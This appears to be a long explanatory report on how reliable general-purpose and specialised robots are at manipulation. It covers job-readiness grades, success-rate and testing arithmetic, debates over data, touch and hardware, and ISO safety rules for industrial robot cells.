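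A more direct test is to take a system that combines a language model with a pretrained movement policy and remove the policy. Huang and colleagues cite a code-writing agent, PyRUA-Lean, that succeeded at 86.7% of simple kitchen tasks and 39.4% of compound ones. Without the policy, those rates fell to 65.6% and 20.0%. The agent could still call other ready-made movements, so the comparison probably understates how much it depended on movement skills from outside the language model.

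The best argument that a general language model can control a robot is that it can write control code. A model that writes a working balance program has turned general knowledge into motor control without recordings of movement. So far this has worked for pendulums and, briefly, for a quadruped. Contact with plates and cloth is much harder to describe in a program.

Anthropic's study included models as recent as Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The Arena tested the last four, but not on driving a humanoid's joints or supervising a VLA. They may do better at both than the models Anthropic tested. The rise from 5.5% in Anthropic's arm tests to 47.8% in the Arena doesn't measure progress between generations, because the Arena gave its models different tasks and much more help with the movements.

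## Where do specialised robots still do better, and by how much?

Even when given ready-made motions, the best general language model completed fewer than half of the Arena's manipulation tasks. Warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, but on a much narrower range of tasks.

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 jobs by how ready robots are to do them. For each job, they assessed the best robot they could find, whatever its shape, on reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new places and objects. Their review doesn't count scripted machines as autonomous, so it leaves out the most specialised robots, such as welding arms.

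### Fourteen jobs in five grades

| Grade | Meaning | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the job | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
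| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job for real, in limited areas or under restrictions | transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and meet its standards of safety and quality | picking items of varying fragility and weight; underwater inspection |

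Robots do only four of the 14 jobs outside the laboratory, and three of those are navigation. Rivière and Denain explain this by arguing that autonomy works where the setting is controlled or the task tolerates small errors. An underwater vehicle can drift slightly off course in the uncontrolled sea and still film the pipe it is inspecting. Picking tolerates less error, because a gripper can crush or drop things, but warehouse operators can arrange everything around the arm.

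Cable insertion is a good test of this explanation because robots have progressed further with it in some settings than in others. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed, even though the cables twist and sag. In a factory, every pack can arrive in the same position. No robot has attempted the full job inside a PC case, where space is tight and the robot can see little.

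The grade for laundry is already out of date. As of February, DYNA's robots had folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, but no robot was commercially folding the full range of ordinary clothes. Two weeks later, Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Weave, whose robots fold customers' washing, including T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers, in a San Francisco laundromat. This fits the definition of a pilot deployment, though remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong.

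The grade for tidying a bedroom should probably stay the same. Figure tested its robot in real homes in September, but the company had rented the homes for the tests, and the robot collected all the toys in only 40% of trials.

### From 52% to over 99%

The results in the table come from Rivière and Denain's review, except for the last row, which comes from Physical Intelligence.

| Job | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Human help |
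|---|---|---|---|
| Picking items in a warehouse | over 99%, possibly 99.9% | close to human | in rare cases |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours (DYNA) | 99.4% | about 60% | none |
| Sorting packages for an hour (Figure) | over 95% | about 4 times slower | not reported |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | about 5 times slower | not reported |
| Putting laces through eyelets (ByteDance) | 83% | about 5 times slower | not reported |
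| Folding harder items such as jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | at least 10 times slower | not reported |
| Varied precision tasks (Physical Intelligence) | 52% on average | about 5 times slower with a key | not reported |

The highest figure has the weakest evidence because it comes from interviews with roboticists, not published counts. The lowest figure comes from a company that says it could have done more to raise it. On the precision tasks, the robots averaged 72% of the possible progress. If each success counts as 100%, the failed attempts averaged about 42%.

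A robot that succeeds 52% of the time fails at least 48 times as often as one that succeeds more than 99% of the time. But the robots do different jobs, and spreading peanut butter is harder than repeatedly folding identical napkins, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to specialisation.

Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain argue that working 20 hours a day makes up for this, but a robot must still work at 40% of human speed or more to match a person's eight-hour shift. At DYNA's 60%, it does 12 hours of human work a day, while a robot three to ten times slower than a person does between two and seven. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can do something else while the robot works.

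The cost of human help depends on how often robots need it and how many robots one person can look after. Ultra, which packs online orders in customers' warehouses with Physical Intelligence's model, reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. If this is a share of time, as it is in Weave's figures, a person helped for about 17 minutes in eight hours. If the robots need help independently of each other, one person looking after ten of them would have two or more needing help at once about 5% of the time. That seems workable for packing parcels, because the work can wait until the helper is free.

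### A cell built for one job

People in Amazon's warehouses place items on fabric shelves more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic system that has done this job over 500,000 times in one warehouse, with human levels of speed and packing density. The target is for it to handle 80% of the items at 300 an hour.

The job is varied in some respects. A single warehouse holds more than a million different items, new ones keep arriving, and elastic bands partly hide what is already in each bin. The engineers handle this variety partly with learned perception and partly by dividing the job among machines.

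A worker first checks each item for damage, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and lays the rest on a conveyor. The items wait in a wall of 32 slots until a set of shelves arrives. Cameras photograph the shelves, and software trained to detect what is behind the bands estimates how much space the robot could make in each bin. A planner then pairs an item with a bin, taking into account the predicted risk of failure and the time required.

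A spinning foam disc turns the item to the right angle. One robot hooks the elastic bands aside while another brings the item to the bin. The second robot's gripper has a thin metal plank that pushes the bin's contents together and a small conveyor belt on each jaw that feeds the item into the gap. The arm travels between known positions, so the engineers computed about 300,000 paths in advance, and the controller only has to adjust one of them slightly.

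Hudson and colleagues preferred several specialised manipulators to fewer general ones because each is more reliable and they can work in parallel. The design also makes many failures easy to recover from. If an item catches on something, the belts reverse to pull it out, and the system can return it to the wall. The disc only has to succeed 98% of the time because it can try again.

Even so, small differences in reliability matter at this speed. At the target rate, one cell makes 6,000 placements in a 20-hour day, so it would fail 60 times at a 99% success rate and six times at 99.9%. Although the cells are called autonomous, they still depend on people. One worker feeds three cells and, at the target rate, has to supply a new item every four seconds.

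### Are general models overtaking the specialists?

In language processing, developers found that adapting a large pretrained model worked better than training a separate model for each task. Rivière and Denain see early signs of the same change in robotics. They point out that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

They also cite the most careful comparison available, by the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of a robot policy. The specialist learned only from demonstrations of the task being tested. The generalist learned from about 1,700 hours of recordings, drawn from public data and over 500 of the institute's own tasks. The fine-tuned generalist started as the generalist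 and then learned from the specialist's demonstrations too.

The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real arms and over 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, the evaluators didn't know which version they were testing. They laid an image of the intended scene over the live camera picture, moved the objects until the two matched, and ran every version from that starting point in random order.

On tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned generalist did clearly better than the specialist in two of the three real tasks and three of the 16 simulated ones. A statistical test found no difference between them in the third real task and 12 of the simulated ones, and the specialist did better in the remaining simulated task. The generalist's advantage was larger under altered conditions, where it did clearly better in 10 of the 16 simulated tasks.

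Without fine-tuning, the generalist did worse than the specialist in three of eight comparisons on real robots and was never clearly better, although an error in preparing its training data may have contributed to this result. Performance without fine-tuning matters for home robots because an owner who asks for something new has no demonstrations to fine-tune the robot on.

The fine-tuned generalist also needed much less data. The specialist never finished setting a breakfast table, and a generalist fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got further on average than the specialist did with all of them.

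Barreiros and colleagues warn that 50 trials usually leave a 95% confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, so a test on a real task could find no difference even when there is a large one. They also made the tasks difficult on purpose, aiming for success rates near 50%, so the absolute rates are a poor measure of how good the robots are.

The larger limitation is that the specialist was the same kind of neural network without the broad training. The researchers didn't compare the generalist with a machine like Amazon's, which has its own gripper, conveyors and planner. Their results are good evidence that broad pretraining helps learned policies, but not that a generalist can replace a purpose-built robot cell.

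### An hour of data for 99%

*GEN-1* (2026), from the start-up Generalist, makes the stronger claim of a 99% average success rate after about one hour of robot data for each task. The model was pretrained without robot data, on half a million hours of human activity recorded with wearable devices.

| Task | Trained from scratch | GEN-0, the previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
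| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company's advertised averages of 19%, 64% and 99% are calculated from these three rows. GEN-1 also folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0. The timing starts when the robot touches the box to fold it, so it excludes fetching the next box.

If these results hold up elsewhere, they add considerably to the February review, in which few object-handling jobs reached 99%. But the version trained from scratch is a weak comparison, because it had to learn from very little data. A manufacturer that wanted a box-folding specialist would collect more data or buy a machine built for the job. Generalist also says that some of the tasks it tried don't reach 99%, and that some uses need higher success rates or speeds.

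GEN-1 needs new training for each of these jobs. Developers start from a general model, but the robot that folds boxes all day works as a specialist. So do the robots at Weave and Ultra, which run versions of Physical Intelligence's model fine-tuned for laundry and order packing, respectively. This approach benefits factories because an hour of data costs far less than weeks of engineering. But a household robot would also have to switch from boxes to dishes without retraining, and a 99% success rate at boxes is no evidence that it can.

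### Turning a generalist into a fast specialist

A generalist can also be used to train a smaller network to replace it. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this for putting a peg in a hole and stacking cups with a real arm. The smaller network first imitated successful runs, then improved through 300 practice attempts per task.

During practice, a separate evaluator network estimated how far the task had progressed and how likely it was to fail. Leaving out discounting and the bonus or penalty at the end of an attempt, the reward for each movement was

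r = α(p′ − p) − βf − cΔt,

where p and p′ are the estimated progress before and after the movement, f is the estimated risk of failure, Δt is the time taken, and α, β and c are constants. Suppose that a peg is misaligned. Pushing harder raises the estimated progress from 0.6 to 0.7 but carries a risk of 0.8, while pulling back lowers the progress to 0.5 with a risk of 0.1. With α = β = 1 and equal times, pushing earns 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 and pulling back earns −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. The network learns to pull back and realign the peg.

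| Controller | Average success on the two tasks |
|---|---|
| π0.5 without adaptation | 45% |
| π0.5 adapted to each task | 80% |
| Compact network after imitation only | 34% |
| Compact network after practice, without the risk penalty | 85% |
| Compact network after practice, with the risk penalty | 92% |

After training, the robot used only the compact network. It responded within about 22 milliseconds in 95% of cases, compared with 94 milliseconds for π0.5. However, Tan and colleagues point out that a faster response doesn't necessarily mean more finished tasks per hour.

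On the same two jobs, the specialist failed 8% of the time and the adapted generalist 20%, or 2.5 times as often. This is a fairer measure of the advantage of specialising than the ratio of 48 between different jobs, and it suggests that much of the larger gap comes from some jobs being harder than others.

Even the 2.5 may overstate the benefit of specialisation, because the compact network was trained by trial and error, while the generalist was trained only to imitate successful runs. Tan and colleagues also trained each version only once. They acknowledge that π0.7 performs about as well as specialised policies on some tasks, and they describe specialisation as a trade-off between performance and the amount of computing required.

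### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, the same limit as for an inspector who counts broken rules. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the constant from 3 to about 4.7, so the developer then needs about 4,700 trials.

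The table shows how long such a test takes for a 12-second job, such as placing an item on Amazon's shelves, and for a 20-minute household chore, including the time to reset the room.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | At 12 seconds each | At 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
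| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 hours | 10,000 hours |

A working cell can pass the 0.1% test during half a day of production. The same test takes 100 times as long for the chore, and someone must scatter the toys again after every trial. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay on robot benchmarks, lists such resets among the difficulties that don't arise when testing language models.

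The same arithmetic applies to the long demonstrations. DYNA's 99.4% success rate on about 850 napkins corresponds to five failures, so its true failure rate could be as high as 1.2%. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without human intervention, but the true intervention rate could still be as high as 3.5%. For packing blocks, which it did 1,800 times without intervention, the upper limit is 0.17%. A run without intervention can still include failures, as DYNA's did, because a robot can fold a napkin badly and carry on.

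These limits also assume that the developer decided before the run began that it would count. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 200 tasks in a row, so a company that films several attempts has a good chance of getting one run without a failure to show.

A robot that must handle more variety needs much more testing. Suppose a household robot does 20 chores, each with ten kinds of object in ten kinds of room, for a total of 2,000 combinations. To show a failure rate below 0.1% for each combination separately, the developer needs 6 million trials without a failure. At 20 minutes per trial, 1,000 robots working around the clock would take 83 days.

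The developer could instead draw 3,000 trials at random from all the combinations, which is enough to put an upper bound on the average failure rate. But a robot with a low average failure rate could still fail every time for an owner whose kitchen matches one particular combination. If all 2,000 combinations are equally common, that one adds only 0.05 percentage points to the average, and there is a 22% chance that none of the 3,000 trials includes it.

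Trials in the same home are also correlated, as in Figure's tests. In the extreme case, the robot either always succeeds or always fails in a given home, depending on the conditions there. A developer who runs 100 trials in each of 30 homes without a failure then learns no more than from one trial in each home, and the robot could still fail in up to 10% of other homes.

Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the developer changes the model, because retraining can change the robot's behaviour on tasks it used to do well. In one of Toyota's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, fine-tuning made the generalist much worse, and in 89 of 200 trials the robot never left its starting position. Physical Intelligence went from π0.5 to π0.7 in about a year. A developer could reuse some of the old evidence by showing that the new version behaves like the old one, but showing this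 would also take many trials.

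## Why is general manipulation still unreliable?

Household robots still fail far more often than once in 1,000 attempts. Helix 2.5, for example, failed in 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. Different roboticists blame a shortage of training data, the lack of touch in that data, the attempt to have robots learn everything instead of engineering part of it, and the robots' hands. Most of the best-known advocates of these explanations have a stake in a company that depends on which explanation is right.

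### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at UC Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots took just under a year to make it. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

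A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens of about three quarters of a word each, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the reading takes

15 × 10¹² × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 86,000 years.

The waiting time is less robust because it assumes that nobody collects data any faster. Collection used to be slow. Google's staff took 17 months to guide 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2, or about 20 per robot per day, according to Understanding AI. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data, or 31 years, with another 10,000 hours arriving every week. Figure pays members of the public to film their chores with an app, and its *Introducing Index* reports a rate of 30 minutes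 of video every second.

| Rate of collection | Years of data per calendar year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's estimate | 1 | 100,000 years |
| Generalist, November 2025 | about 60 | about 1,700 years |
| Index at its announcement | 1,800 | about 56 years |
| Index at 100 times that rate, if Figure's planned growth refers to uploads | 180,000 | about 7 months |

The rates in the table are for different kinds of data. Goldberg counts only video that comes with a robot's motor commands, and by that standard Index adds nothing, because a phone films a person's hands without recording forces or joint angles. He also points out that YouTube already holds about 35,000 years of video. If any video counted, the gap would have been at most a factor of three before Figure started. Goldberg doesn't expect computers to extract precise finger movements from ordinary video in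 the foreseeable future. He accepts that simulated data works well for walking and flying, but says it doesn't work well for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Figure's rate also counts uploads. The company discards poor, fraudulent and near-duplicate videos, so the usable dataset grows more slowly.

Robots may also need less data than chatbots, contrary to the assumption behind Goldberg's comparison. Most robot models already contain general knowledge from text and images, and a three-year-old child, with at most three years of experience, is more dexterous than any robot. Moravec would reply that most of the child's dexterity comes from evolution rather than experience.

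The value of an hour of data also depends heavily on its variety. Ambi's 22 years of data, collected by sorting over 100 million packages, far exceed the largest dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but its robots still only handle packages. By contrast, 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places, so the average place accounts for less than nine hours. Generalist found that quality and diversity matter more than volume. In the π0.7 experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the data did more harm than removing a random fifth. These results suggest that robots mainly lack varied data, and that years of data are a poor measure of the gap.

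### What the scaling results measure

Generalist claims that data no longer limits robotics. Its evidence is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data in its pretraining:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α.

L is the error in predicting the next recorded movement after fine-tuning on a new task, D is the number of recordings in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. If α were 0.2, doubling the data would reduce the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. Generalist would have to expand its dataset from 270,000 hours to 8.6 million, which would take 16 years at 10,000 hours a week.

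Generalist measured this error on 16 sets of tasks, and more pretraining reduced it on all of them. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Success rates on real robots also rose with pretraining, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model they were running. They reached 99% at most, on some tasks where the robot also had plenty of task-specific data. The company used the formula to extrapolate the error in handling clothes after pretraining on a billion recordings.

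Inferring reliability from prediction error is a further extrapolation. The error is an average over the whole movement, but success may depend on a few moments of contact. A model could improve its path across the table and still close the gripper 5 mm too high. The formula doesn't give a success rate, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much data would raise that rate from 99% to 99.9%.

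The company's later models need much less data for each new task. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), a robot succeeded 59% of the time on ten simple tasks after the model received a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Ten small updates to the model, based on five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised the success rate to 83%. The prediction error was still falling after eight months of pretraining, although Generalist also changed the model's design and training methods during that time. These results are good evidence that broad data helps robots learn new tasks quickly, but weaker evidence about reliability, since the robot still failed 17% of the time on short, simple tasks.

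华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* reports that Figure claims to have measured a scaling law for transfer from people to humanoids, and has committed $3.5 billion in computing power to training Helix. But the test in 30 homes compared only two models, one with Index and one without it, which isn't enough to show how much the next tenfold increase in data would help. If each tenfold increase halved the failure rate, 100 times as much data would reduce it from 44% to 11%, but reaching 1% would take almost 300,000 times as much.

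### What fingertips sense

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and now make wheeled warehouse robots, thinks companies like Figure are collecting the wrong data. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that a robot can't learn to use its hands well from video, because video leaves out touch.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation, which helps people feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Pacinian corpuscles, deeper in the skin, detect other vibrations, and Ruffini endings respond when the skin stretches. Other sensors measure muscle length and tendon tension.

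Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. This is only one person doing one task, and she did light the match. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which a robot that learns from video doesn't have.

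Brooks argues that machine learning's earlier successes in speech recognition, image recognition and language relied on input that engineers had already put into a suitable form. For example, speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone networks that preserve what a listener needs. People have ways to record, store and replay sound and images, but not touch, so Brooks infers that a learning system for dexterity has no suitable input to start from. His argument explains why touch data is scarce, but it doesn't prove that a robot needs touch data, because some other input might contain enough of the same information.

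Whether cameras can replace touch depends partly on timing. A wrist camera can show rubber fingertips deforming under pressure, but π0.7 may take about 0.6 seconds to respond to a change in its images. A glass that slips out of the gripper falls 90 cm from a counter to the floor in 0.43 seconds. People tighten their grip when they feel the first vibration of a slip. A robot could do the same with a slip sensor and a small, fast controller in the hand, even if a slower model did everything else.

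Robot hands vary in what they sense. Physical Intelligence's grippers have no force sensors, while Figure's fingertips can detect a weight of three grams. A single force reading, however sensitive, doesn't show where on the finger an object is pressing or which way it is starting to slide. Brooks describes an experimental MIT device, a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 cm from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records its touch sensor readings, and the wearer can feel forces at the joints.

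Robots that rely on vision alone have had mixed results. Brooks cites Holson's household challenges as examples of the dexterity that humanoids lack, and Physical Intelligence's robots have since done most of them without force sensors. This is evidence against the claim that touch is essential for such tasks. But the robots were slow and failed about half the time, roughly as one would expect from the numbed fingers. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that practice with a few hours of data could speed up precise work. If those robots also had only cameras, part of the problem was a lack of practice.

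Figure's 2026 home tests are weak evidence against Brooks. He agrees with Holson that folding towels doesn't require touch, because a robot can see its grasp and an error of 1 to 3 cm does no harm. Figure's *Project Go-Big* (2025), the human-video project he criticised, had only shown a robot learning to walk through cluttered homes. GEN-1.5 opened jars and zippers and took money out of wallets, which are better tests of dexterity. But it also uses sensors other than cameras, so its success doesn't show that vision is enough.

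Recordings of people can also capture some of the benefits of touch, because the people could feel what they were doing. Generalist says its wearable devices capture faster and smoother movements than teleoperation, which is slower partly because operators get no force feedback. A model can copy those movements, but it can't learn when to tighten its grip if the person did so because of a vibration that no sensor recorded.

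### Engineering now or learning later

Goldberg thinks the quickest way to close the data gap is to combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide the job into modules, such as one that estimates an object's position and one that plans a path to it, and design many of them using geometry and physics. They can test, repair or replace each module separately. The combined system becomes reliable enough to sell, and the robots then collect data while they work. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel, and says Ambi and Waymo, which runs robot taxis, both have one.

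Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. If the 22 years of data cover all 100 million packages, each one took about 7 seconds. That is roughly 500 an hour, so three drops an hour would be a failure rate of 0.6%. Amazon's stowing robots, which use learned perception and precomputed paths, also follow Goldberg's approach. But both companies' robots do narrow jobs, and Goldberg relies on them gradually moving into similar ones. Ambi has gone from sorting packages to stacking them, which is still very different from loading a dishwasher.

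The opposing view is that learned models will replace engineered modules, as they have in other fields. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued more generally in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that use more computing power tend to beat those that build in human knowledge. Physical Intelligence expects robotics to follow language processing in this respect. Goldberg accepts that learning will win eventually, but he disagrees with the company about how long that will take and what should control robots in the meantime.

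In practice, the two approaches overlap. π0.7 passes its joint targets to a conventional PD controller. Automation World reports that Skild AI, which has raised about $1.4 billion to build one model for any robot, gets nearly all its early revenue from narrow uses such as security and inspection. Its business therefore resembles Goldberg's plan, whether or not its software does.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, also believes in large learned models, but in his essay *Sporks of AGI* he warns against cheap substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation, videos of people, and recordings made with hand-held grippers. A robot can learn from these only where they have something in common with the robot. Engineers can increase the resemblance, for example by hiding the human hand in a video. But more capable models are better at telling the substitute from the robot, so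 engineers have to hide more, and the model loses information it could have used. Levine concludes that substitutes should supplement robot data rather than replace it.

One reader objected that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills, before they face strong opponents. Another argued that for a humanoid with fingers, video of human hands may be closer to the robot's own data than data from a robot with a simple gripper. Generalist's results support these readers to some extent. Its models learned from people, without any robot data in pretraining, and the larger ones benefited more, even though Levine's argument suggests they would be better at distinguishing human data from robot data. But GEN-1 still needed about an hour of robot data for each task to reach 99%, so the human data supplemented robot data and did not replace it.

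Levine and Goldberg agree that robots should eventually learn from their own work. In a 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine discussed ways for robot models to improve on the job. RECAP, by Amin and colleagues, is one such method. A robot has to be useful before anyone will let it practise at work, which supports Goldberg's approach in the short term.

### Hands, batteries and price

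According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robots still have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Automation World reports that hands with many fingers and tendons break and are hard to calibrate.

A hand with many joints also has many parts that can fail. If each joint independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, a gripper with one joint has a 1% chance of needing repair that month, a hand with 22 joints has about a 20% chance (1 − 0.99²²), and a pair of those hands has about a 36% chance. A small change, such as a slack tendon, may be worse for a learned controller than a complete break, because the robot keeps working while its fingers no longer go where the model predicts.

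Market Business News reports that Figure's previous humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours. A household robot working three hours a day would take 14 months to run that long. The running time is encouraging for the robot as a whole, but we can't tell from it how often somebody had to repair a hand, and handling sheet metal doesn't expose the hands to the water and grease of a kitchen.

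Battery life explains very little of the 44% failure rate in Figure's tests, though it may help explain why home robots are rare. Gulf News lists long battery life among the things a home robot would still need, but battery life mainly limits how much work a robot can do. A flat battery doesn't make a robot miss a grasp, and a robot that runs for four hours and charges for two can still work 16 hours a day.

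Cheaper robots would also help indirectly, by making it easier to collect data and replace worn hands. 1X charges $20,000 for its Neo humanoid or $499 a month, so buying it outright saves money only if it lasts more than 40 months. Brooks doesn't expect prices to fall the way they did for computer chips, because a robot that lifts real objects can't shrink indefinitely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his estimate that robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, which might allow a fourfold reduction in price, to $5,000 for Neo.

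In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that a lack of intelligence, rather than hardware, has held robots back. Surgery supports their view, because surgeons do delicate work through da Vinci robots, which have no human-like hands. But the sleeve that was too narrow for Physical Intelligence's gripper shows that hardware can also be the limit.

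### Experiments that could separate the explanations

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Train the same model on 1, 10 and 100 times as much varied data, and count whole chores finished in new homes | The failure rate keeps falling by a similar factor at each step |
| No touch | Train matched models with and without fingertip readings, on tasks such as lighting a match | Touch helps a lot, and more video doesn't close the gap |
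| Wrong method | Give a combined system and a fully learned one the same robot, data and budget | The combined system fails less often, and keeps its lead as the data grows |
| Weak hardware | Have experts steer the same robot through the same task | The experts fail about as often as the controller |

Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test was a version of the last experiment, and its expert operators did about as well as π0.7. The arms may have limited both, but the operators also lacked practice with those arms and couldn't feel the cloth. The researchers could test these two explanations by letting the operators practise and by giving them a device that passes on the forces, like the one from MIT. If practised operators who could feel the cloth still did no better, the arms and grippers would be the likely cause.

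## How is a narrow robot made safe by rules written in advance?

Engineers write safety rules for an industrial robot before it starts work. These rules don't depend on how well the robot does its job, because an arm that follows its program perfectly can still break the bones of a worker who steps into its path. A robot can also fail at its job without hurting anybody, as when a welding arm misses the seam and the factory scraps the part.

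### Hazards in a welding cell

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), usually known by its number, ISO 12100, covers machines of every kind. It gives designers five steps to take in order:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse they can reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and the situations that expose people to them.
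3. Estimate the risk of each one, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.
4. Decide whether the risk needs to be lower.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk.

The designers repeat the steps if necessary, for example when a new fence creates a corner where the arm could trap somebody. They also have to assume that every hazard will eventually cause harm if nobody addresses it.

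Foreseeable misuse is use that the designer didn't intend but that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". In a welding cell, a worker might reach over the fence to free a stuck part, or tape down the gate switch to save time. The designer can't dismiss either as the worker's fault.

In the last step, designers first try to change the machine itself. They add guards and protective devices for the hazards that remain, and then warn people about whatever risk is left. Some possible measures for a welding cell are:

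| Hazard | Change to the design | Safeguard | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving arm | Put the loading station beyond the arm's reach | A gate that stops the arm when it opens | Training on how to enter the cell |
| Closing clamps | Make the gap too narrow for a finger | Clamps that close only while the worker presses two buttons | A warning sign on the fixture |
| Light from the arc | Weld on the far side of the turntable | An opaque screen | Instructions to wear a mask |

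Even simple safeguards have gaps that the designer has to notice. The two buttons keep both of the worker's hands away from the clamps, but they don't protect a colleague who is holding the part.

The risk estimates are usually rough. In its guidance on risk assessment, the Bureau of Indian Standards tells designers that the choice of method matters less than the process, and that the benefit comes from discipline rather than precise results. This is reasonable for a welding cell, where overlooking a hazard is a bigger problem than getting a probability slightly wrong. But the discipline only helps with hazards that somebody on the team can think of.

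### From the arm to the application

ISO 10218 sets more specific rules for industrial robots and takes precedence over ISO 12100 where the two differ. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who combine the robot with a tool, fixtures and other machines.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. Integrators used to assess the robot system, meaning the arm, its tool and the equipment around it. They now assess the whole application, which also includes the workpieces and the task program. Only an application can be safe to work beside, because an arm that is harmless while it moves foam blocks may be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver. For this reason, ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot".

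Integrators also have to consider more stages of the cell's life. The list of human tasks in the risk assessment has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes commissioning, changes to the application, and disposal.

Finally, the manufacturer and the integrator have to check that the measures work. ISO gives the manufacturer a table of nearly 19 pages that lists ways to verify each design requirement, such as inspection or measurement. If a robot has no built-in function that limits its stopping time or distance, the manufacturer measures both at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach. The integrator needs these figures to decide how far people must stay from the arm.

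### Circuits that don't trust the controller

ISO defines a safety function as a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping the arm when the gate opens is an example. In a typical design, the gate switch has two separate contacts, and opening the gate breaks both circuits. A safety controller monitors the circuits and, if either breaks, cuts power to the motors through two relays in series. If one contact or relay sticks, the other still stops the arm, and the mismatch prevents a restart until someone repairs the fault. A cut wire also breaks a circuit, so it stops the arm too.

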